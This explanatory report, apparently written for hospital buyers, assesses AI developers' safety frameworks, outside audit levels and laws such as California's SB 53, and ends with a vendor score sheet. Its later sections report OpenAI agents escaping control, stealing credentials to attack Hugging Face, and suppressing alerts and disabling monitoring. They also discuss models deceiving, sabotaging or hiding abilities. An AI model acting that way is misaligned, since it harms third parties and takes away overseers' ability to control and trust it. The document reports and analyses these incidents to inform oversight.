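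All these figures are invented. Nobody knows the real publication rates, because there is no agreed list of careless AI developers. Researchers have studied a similar question in the chemical industry, where they could compare companies' promises with their pollution.

### What happened when chemical companies made voluntary promises

The American chemical industry's trade association created a code of conduct called Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster. Members promised to keep reducing their pollution, and their chief executives signed a self-assessment every year. Until 2002 the programme did not require outside certification, and it had no penalties for members who fell short. Supporters of such programmes argue that joining one signals better risk management.

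Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* compared members' plants with similar plants owned by other companies, and corrected for the fact that companies chose whether to join. In a working version of the study, members' plants did not reduce their pollution intensity any more than the others did. In several versions of the analysis, the toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity of members' plants rose 7 to 9% relative to the others.

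The published analysis covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting pollution by about 4% a year. The estimates in the two versions differ too much for the exact figure to be reliable, but neither version found that members did better on average.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found signs that companies that had more trouble reducing pollution were more likely to join, perhaps to learn from other members. A customer who took membership as evidence of a clean company could therefore have been badly misled. But some companies might cut pollution to protect the programme's reputation even if others do not. They found falls in pollution intensity attributable to the programme at a small subset of plants, and significant rises at a much larger subset.

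Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005, but this did not clearly solve the problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. The 86% in the invented example therefore depends on an audit that careless developers would find hard to pass.

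The comparison with AI is imperfect. Chemical plants report their emissions to a public register, so researchers could check results, but no register records how close a model came to enabling a catastrophe. On the other hand, a few famous AI developers probably receive more scrutiny than most chemical companies did, so breaking a promise could do them more harm.

### "May", "as appropriate" and "if deemed necessary"

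Discretionary wording lets the developer decide something the text could have specified, which makes the promise hard to break. Stelling and colleagues score such wording lower because one purpose of a framework is to let people examine a developer's plans before a danger arises.

A commitment that says a developer "may" do something leaves it free to do nothing. xAI's August 2025 revision introduced the word into several commitments. It also added the phrase "As necessities dictate, we may also provide", which lets the company decide both whether something is necessary and whether to provide it.

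A commitment to act "as appropriate" lets the developer set the standard. G42 undertakes to get outside advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate", so it could consult nobody and say that no advice was appropriate. But G42 also commits to an external audit of its compliance every year, and a buyer can find out whether an audit took place without knowing G42's opinions.

Google DeepMind's framework used to firmly require updates to its safety cases, but now requires them only "if deemed necessary", which lets the company decide when the duty applies. Version 2.0 also listed the evidence that monitoring after release would use, including incidents of misuse and the results of further testing. Version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring", so readers no longer have a list that might show when an update is due.

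A promise to "develop" something can be just as loose without using any of these phrases. Stelling and colleagues quote Anthropic's commitment to develop plans for auditing and assessing its security programme. Anthropic could keep that promise by writing a plan, even a poor one.

Not all discretion weakens a commitment. If a developer must apply a fixed set of safeguards and "may" add others, that option can only make the commitment stricter. The statement that OpenAI's board "may reverse a decision" gives the board power over the company's executives. A buyer should therefore check who has the choice and whether they could use it to do less than the text otherwise requires.

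Even detailed decision procedures can leave the outcome open. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve developers at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, one of the better results in governance. But executives keep the final say in most cases. The frameworks specify who will decide and what they will consider, but not what result would make them refuse.

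### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the framework clause by clause using affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do. A text can request, demand, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse an action. Demands and refusals are the strongest because people cannot work around them. A sign asking drivers to slow down is a request, while a locked gate is a refusal.

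One analysis compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. It found no demands in the framework. The framework requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in three others. In the remaining 18, it allows OpenAI to evaluate the risks but does not request it.

The analysis classed only one clause about OpenAI's decision-makers as a refusal. That clause lets executives decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so the firmest rule in the analysis prevents the group from blocking the people it advises. The chief executive, or someone they designate, also appoints the group's members and chair and is responsible for resourcing the work.

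Other parts of the study are less persuasive. A framework for catastrophic risks does not have to cover all 24 categories, many of which, such as unequal performance across groups, call for other methods. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucinations and several other problems outside the framework. They also argue that by removing the "medium" capability level from the text, OpenAI encourages the release of models at that level. OpenAI said the level had played no part in its operations, and deleting an unused label is at most weak encouragement.

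Their broadest argument is that the framework cannot demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". This is true of every voluntary framework, including one with numerical limits and a yearly audit, so it cannot help a buyer choose between them. The clause-by-clause results are more useful because frameworks can differ on those points. For example, another developer's framework could give the safety group a veto, which this one does not.

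In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the framework more clearly structured than before, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify what level of assurance OpenAI must reach.

OpenAI's competitor clause is partly checkable. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company must judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that comparison. Anyone could check for a public acknowledgement, and experts with enough information could compare the safeguards. Only the condition about a meaningful increase relies entirely on OpenAI's own judgement, so it would be inaccurate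 to call the whole framework "unscorable".

### Whether uncertainty justifies vague wording

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2026, defends flexibility in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that a company that commits too early can get stuck with measures that do little for safety. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose, and some may come to resent safety work in general.

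Anthropic's experience with its ASL-3 protections shows how uncertain risk assessment can be. The company activated them because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule based on a clear line between safe and dangerous models would have fitted this situation badly.

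In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argued that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. On this view, a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, which the text did not list as a condition. Karnofsky responded to the complaint that people had relied on the promise by saying that there was probably some truth in it, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

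Karnofsky may well be right that flexibility leads to better decisions. But the buyer then has to trust the people making those decisions, and vague wording gives the buyer no new reason to trust them. His argument defends the developer's choice to publish a loose framework, but it doesn't make the framework more informative.

A developer can also keep its methods flexible while committing to a fixed procedure. It could admit that it doesn't yet know the right threshold, and still promise to publish its reasoning before every release, name the person who made the decision, and let an outside expert publish a dissent. Anyone could check whether it kept those promises, and none of them requires the developer to predict what future models will be able to do.

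Scientific uncertainty explains some of the vagueness. A framework combining the best provisions from all twelve would score 74% for measures against theft of a model but only 40% for measures against its misuse, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow from established cybersecurity practice only for preventing theft. But all twelve developers scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, which a company can promise despite scientific uncertainty.

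### Frameworks as tools for staff

A framework may reduce risk inside a company even if outsiders learn little from it. Stelling and colleagues distinguish frameworks that help a developer learn from those that let others hold that developer accountable, and conclude that current frameworks are better suited to learning.

Karnofsky gives the most detailed account of how this works. He believes that Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses without something very like its policy. Researchers prioritized the Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them. Other teams then had to build the filters into live products, keep their running costs low, handle complaints about blocked requests, decide on exemptions and make sure that partner platforms ran the same filters. The policy gave busy people in different departments a shared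 goal. Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal was worth the effort. He led the later rewrite, so he is hardly neutral, but he saw the work up close.

Karnofsky's account also suggests that the framework worked best where it was concrete. Staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard had to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model. If people inside the company could not agree on what it required, a hospital reading it on a website had little chance of working it out. For the next standard, ASL-4, Karnofsky found the goals "daunting and abstract", and the earlier urgency disappeared.

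OpenAI restricted work with Astra because the model might be Critical, which is further evidence that thresholds can affect what a company does. A framework can therefore make its own developer more careful, a possibility the first premise leaves out. The buyer benefits from that care whether or not it can measure the effect. But the buyer cannot tell from the text alone which developers' staff take the framework seriously, and the chemical industry's experience is a warning against assuming that they all do.

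### Gaming and hidden good practice

If buyers start rewarding specific frameworks, developers will learn to write them. Stelling and colleagues accept that public scoring may encourage developers to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Suppose consultants begin to sell a good template and a lenient audit, so that 90% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones now have a specific, audited framework. A buyer who was 50% sure that a developer was careful would then be only 64% sure after finding such a framework, compared with 86% before consultants sold them.

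The remedy is to base part of the score on something a company cannot supply by rewriting its framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, and to protect their criteria from gaming. They also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". A developer that knows the checklist can improve its wording to match, but it has to improve its safeguards if it knows it will be tested with 300 jailbreak attempts it hasn't seen.

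*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) uses a mathematical model of environmental reporting and finds that pressure from activists deters companies from exaggerating their record but leads some to disclose less. An AI developer that expects criticism for every imperfect result might likewise stop publishing results. Buyers can reduce this incentive by treating silence as worse than an admission of weakness.

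A developer with good practices may also get a low score. It might keep its strongest procedures private because attackers could exploit the details, or because its lawyers fear that a precise promise will create liability. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such a company could score below one with weaker procedures and clearer documents. They reply that the liability is part of the accountability a framework should provide. This is a fair answer for a promise about when to stop, but less so for the details of a security system.

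In the invented example, 40 of the 100 careful developers had no specific, audited framework, so a buyer who finds none should still put the chance that the developer is careful at 31%, and should not conclude that it is careless. But assurance means justified confidence, and a company's private good practice does not justify confidence until someone outside the company has seen it. A developer with good reasons for secrecy can show its procedures to an independent auditor instead of publishing them, and for some criteria Stelling and colleagues give credit for outside checks in place of firm public promises.

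### How much assurance is left

Despite these objections, a vague framework still gives outsiders little assurance. A buyer can learn from it which risks the developer is willing to name and roughly how it plans to deal with them, but very little about whether the developer will follow the plan when doing so becomes expensive. The objections do show that such a framework can still be valuable and that the developer's model may still be safe, since staff may use a loosely worded framework well and a developer may do more than it promises.

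Most frameworks are vague only in parts. G42's framework promises a yearly audit, but it also promises to take advice "as deemed appropriate". A buyer can give credit for the first promise and none for the second. Specific promises without an audit deserve some credit too. If 80% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones would make them, they would raise a buyer's belief that a developer is careful from 50% to 62%, well below the 86% for a demanding audit.

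Even if a vendor kept every promise in its framework, those promises might not be adequate. Karnofsky, who prefers Anthropic's new policy to its old one, doubts that either could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

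## Whether developers keep to their frameworks: track record, audits and law

A buyer also needs to know how often developers keep their promises. Outsiders have to piece together a record from published documents, complaints by watchdogs and, recently, a lawsuit. Auditors can see more than the public can. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that breaks its own framework.

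### What companies did after promising the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find weaknesses, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

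*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

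The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero. This commitment had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

A company that protected its weights without disclosing it would have scored zero, the same as one that did nothing, which limits what the study shows about conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and they have good reason to keep their defences secret, since the details could help thieves. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own, so they have fewer weights to protect.

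The study is more convincing about the design of the commitments. The White House collected the promises without creating any way to monitor whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies could report what they have done to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway.

xAI, which was not among the 16, gave buyers even less to go on in July 2025. It released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards, and published the card only the following month. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had commissioned outside safety tests, but it did not name the testers. A company deciding in July whether to build on Grok 4 had no model card to read and no named tester to ask. xAI's safety framework was still a draft, so it is hard to call the release a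 broken promise.

### Cases from 2026

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the framework's High level for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework requires safeguards at that level against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

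OpenAI denied this, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The company said the safeguards apply only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

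That defence relies heavily on OpenAI's own judgement. The company published its clarification alongside the release it was meant to justify. It said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it used substitute tests and the opinions of its staff, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An outsider cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI complied under its own reading of the clause but not under the Midas Project's.

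The best evidence of a developer keeping its framework also comes from OpenAI, which applied its Critical rules to Astra before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold. After the Hugging Face incident, it also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and reviewed each job before letting it resume. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the tighter security caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. Nearly all the details come from OpenAI, though.

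In September the Midas Project made a second accusation. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the group said the company had not published them for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim should be easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because a reader can look for the assessments without measuring a model's autonomy.

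California made more serious allegations, about the Hugging Face incident itself, when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

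OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state still has to prove its allegations in court.

Even if the allegations are true, someone who had read only OpenAI's published framework could not have discovered a breach of private internal policies. The state says it had trouble too, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, a hospital is unlikely to learn details through a questionnaire that the state could not get by subpoena.

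All these cases concern OpenAI, but they do not show that it keeps its promises less often than other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI is also unusually easy to accuse because its framework contains specific rules and it publishes a lot about its models. A lack of complaints about a developer with a vaguer framework does not show that the developer complies with it.

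### What an outside audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues distinguish several activities that companies call "third-party testing." An evaluation measures something about a model or a company, such as how many hacking tests a model passes. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's claim that it ran those tests before release. In an audit, a qualified outsider systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims, and may both evaluate and verify.

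Most outside work on frontier models is evaluation. A laboratory might find that a model is good at hacking without checking whether the developer followed its own release procedure. A buyer who wants to know whether a developer follows its framework needs verification, which requires access to internal records.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit supports. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

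| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditors can see | What they can conclude | What they could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | They found no glaring problem in that system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
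| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, safety cases, decision records and past incidents, plus interviews with staff | Practice matched policy in the areas they sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Their findings about the company are highly likely to be true | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
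| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Their findings hold even if the company tries to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

How thoroughly an auditor could check the invented promise to run 50 hacking tests before every release depends on the assurance level. An AAL-1 auditor could read the company's account of the tests and try some attacks, but would largely have to trust the account. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the tests, read the release checklist, interview staff and confirm that customers received the model the company had tested. An AAL-3 auditor would follow each release decision as it happened. At AAL-4, several independent teams would also look for signs that the company was secretly running another model it had not tested.

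In December 2025 the best outside work had reached only AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and developers could influence the timing of assessments and what evaluators published. Brundage and colleagues forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible in early to mid-2026, provided that companies and auditors developed common methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

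METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, from February to March and from August to October. It also lists evaluations conducted in partnership with developers, including one of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR conducts these evaluations partly to try out arrangements for outside evaluators. A partnership with METR does not necessarily amount to an AAL-2 audit, so a buyer should ask what records METR saw and whether it checked the developer's own claims.

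An accurate audit can still mislead a buyer if the auditor examined the wrong thing. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. An auditor who examined only the public version of ChatGPT in early July might have found that its safeguards worked and learned nothing about the experimental agents that attacked Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal models, computing hardware and decision-making.

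Audits also go out of date. A developer can change a model's filters, tools or instructions without changing the model itself, so an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A hospital with a two-year contract would need to know when the developer's last audit stopped applying.

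Continuous monitoring would help, but it can fail, and an AAL-3 auditor has to assume that it works. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A model might therefore interfere with an auditor's evidence even if the company is honest.

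The auditor's independence also matters, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods before people move between an auditor and a developer. They would bar the audited company from paying the auditor at AAL-3. Their proposals mostly concern models whose weights are private, so a buyer of a product built on one of Mistral's open models would need a different kind of check.

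### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, looks for public evidence of how companies responded to the findings of third-party evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

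The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a particular measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or limiting access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

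That standard is demanding, so the true share of findings that companies ignored is probably lower than 86%, though nobody outside the companies can tell by how much. A company might fix a problem quietly, or without crediting the people who found it. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes revealed problems that developers then addressed.

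The lack of a public response is a problem for buyers. If a laboratory reports that people can easily get around a model's safeguards, the hospital needs to know whether the developer has fixed them. The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal rules for responding to findings and following them up, like those in sectors such as food, drugs and transport.

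AI companies support outside assessment in principle but want to keep more control over it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, accepts that outsiders can help confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement a company's expertise, but it recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate". In the web version of its report, the Forum gives the example of outsiders confirming that a company's internal tests measure risk effectively.

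Companies can reasonably have some discretion over assessments, since few people are qualified to test for biological weapons and the details of such tests can be dangerous. But a company that decides when an assessment is appropriate can avoid one when it expects bad news. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors widen an investigation if they find a problem. A buyer can ask who decided what the assessors would test, and whether they could publish an unfavourable result.

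The age and method of an evaluation matter too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A hospital whose assistant will book appointments should look for tests in which the model used tools and carried out a task from start to finish.

### What California's law requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its rules on frameworks apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework, and review it at least once a year, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*.

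SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, deployment decisions, the security of model weights, incident response, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

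Anyone can read the framework on the developer's website. The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, so launching without one, as happened with Grok 4, could now be a violation. Assessments of risk from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than the public, according to the law firm O'Melveny, so buyers are unlikely to see them.

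California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), no one else can sue over a violation, although whistleblowers can sue if a developer retaliates against them. A hospital that discovered a broken commitment could report it to the Attorney General but could not use SB 53 to recover its losses.

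SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any. State senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, originally contained a section on third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Wiener has predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

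The Hugging Face attack exposed another gap in the law. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model generally counts only if it results in death or injury, and the attack, which involved stealing credentials to break into another company's servers, injured nobody. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not have to disclose the attack and did so voluntarily. Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener has called the gap a mistake.

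In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories write a framework covering severe risks, with measurable risk tiers and the safeguards for each. They give the framework to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the Act since August 2026.

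New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law modelled on SB 53. The Next Web describes the New York and Illinois laws as stronger than California's.

| Law | What the framework covers | Who can read it | Who enforces the law | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
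| California's SB 53 | Ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and governance | Everyone | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | Severe risks, measurable risk tiers and safeguards | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Everyone | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

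For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission would have to show a breach of the AI Act, though, because the code carries no fines.

Europe's code also covers more of the risks that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine. In their classification, the code fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended AI behaviour, while the California and New York laws cover each only partly. All three fully cover information security. A hospital in California may therefore learn something useful from documents a developer prepared for Europe, if the developer will share them.

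### Whether a fine rewards vague promises

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to remove anything precise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low minimum standard because a company can adopt a safety plan of its choice and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

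Suppose that a developer in a hurry skips a promised test before one release in ten. If it has promised to run 50 named tests, the state might have a 50% chance of finding out and proving a violation. The expected fine is then:

0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million = $50,000 per release

If the developer has promised only "appropriate testing", the chance of proving a violation might be 2%, which would lower the expected fine to $2,000. The probabilities are invented, but the expected fine would fall whenever vague wording makes a violation harder to prove. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI relied partly on the ambiguity of its own text.

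The incentive is probably small. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, about every 26 minutes, so a single fine would hardly affect its decisions. Even at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, a developer takes in more than that in a day. Repeated violations would cost more, but bad publicity and the loss of large customers would probably matter more than the fines. Those two risks give some developers a reason to be specific.

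California can also limit how vague a framework may be. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds, so leaving them out entirely would violate the law. In implementing the law, California still has to decide how detailed that description must be, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). If the state accepts "we use appropriate thresholds", the law will reward vagueness, but the state could instead require a named test and a result that triggers action.

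Developers can also be sued under general consumer law. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, alleges that the company's broad assurances about safety and monitoring are misleading. A developer that writes vaguely to avoid breaking SB 53 could still face such a claim if its conduct falls far short of what its words led people to expect.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

After the Midas Project's first complaint in February, the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. As far as public reports show, California had not imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December.

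The state moved faster after the Hugging Face attack. In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit followed seven weeks later.

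The first page of the complaint cites two laws, California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The total therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations, and 400 of them would equal one maximum fine under SB 53.

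A court order could matter more than the money. California wants OpenAI to monitor its models, secure its testing environments, and give up any profits from the practices the state is challenging. An enforceable order to monitor agents would give buyers better evidence than a promise in a framework. But the attack happened in July and the state sued in November, so even unusually quick enforcement came too late to prevent harm.

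The law may change again soon. By the time of the subpoena, Newsom had signed two more bills on AI safeguards and an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

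In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to discourage state regulation of AI. In late September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a voluntary accord with him that commits them to "robust internal controls". A buyer that relies on SB 53 should check each year that the law still applies.

### Why compliance does not show that a threshold is strict enough

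The hospital can learn from an audit whether a developer's claims are true, and a law can make breaking a promise more expensive. But a developer could pass the audit and obey the law while still accepting too much risk. If its framework permitted a 5% chance each year of a billion-dollar cyberattack, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the developer had followed the framework, and the Attorney General would have no broken commitment to punish.

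Auditors could also examine whether the threshold itself makes sense. At AAL-2 they would check most or all of the developer's safety case, which could reveal that the threshold rests on a weak argument. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against, and no agreed standard yet sets how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards.

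SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds but lets the developer choose them. For example, a company that withholds any model that passes more than 10 of its 50 hacking tests could raise the limit to 40 and still comply with the law, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

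## Using safety-framework maturity in a purchasing decision

A hospital cannot stop a developer from raising its limit from 10 hacking tests to 40, but it can notice the change and give the developer a lower score. Without AI specialists, the hospital needs questions that a procurement officer can answer from documents, and a rule for scoring each answer.

### A one-page score sheet

The sheet below has ten questions worth up to 2 marks each. The first six concern the framework's text, and the other four concern what the developer has done. Dividing the total by four gives a score out of 5. A zero on question 1 makes the total zero, because a developer with no framework has made no promises to assess.

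| Question | Evidence to ask for | 0 marks | 1 mark | 2 marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Does a framework cover the model in this product? | Names of all models and their developers; the current framework | No framework, or the vendor will not name the model | A framework exists but may not cover this model | The current framework clearly covers it |
| 2. How much risk will the developer accept? | The clause that sets the limit | No limit, or only "acceptable" risk | A severity of harm, such as a number of deaths | A severity and a probability |
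| 3. When does a model need more protection? | Capability thresholds | None, or only words such as "significant" | Observable results for some risks | Observable results for every risk covered |
| 4. How well must the safeguards work? | Safeguard thresholds | Only "appropriate" safeguards | Specific safeguards or aims, but no pass mark | A pass mark that a tester could check |
| 5. What happens if they fall short? | Stopping commitment; any competitor clause | Nothing, or the developer "may" pause | A firm commitment with broad exceptions | A firm commitment that states what stops and what allows a restart |
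| 6. Who can overrule the executives? | Roles and powers of boards and committees | Nobody, or the text doesn't say | A separate group can object on the record | A board or outside body can block a release |
| 7. What did tests of this model find? | Model card or risk report | The developer published nothing | Some results, but no comparison with the thresholds | Results for every threshold, published by launch day |
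| 8. Which outsiders have checked? | Their report, with its scope and date | None, or unnamed testers | A named outsider tested the model | A named outsider also compared internal records with the framework |
| 9. How does the developer revise the framework? | Old versions and change log | It changes the text without explanation | It keeps dated versions and a change log | It also gives a reason for every weakened clause |
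| 10. Has the developer kept its promises? | Vendor's written answer; press and court reports | A confirmed breach that it hid or has not corrected | No known breach, or one that it disclosed and corrected | An outside check found that it kept them over the past year |

Two staff members should mark the sheet separately and copy out the sentence that supports each mark. If they disagree and the wording supports both of them, they should use the lower mark, because it is hard to hold a vendor to a clause that two careful readers interpret differently.

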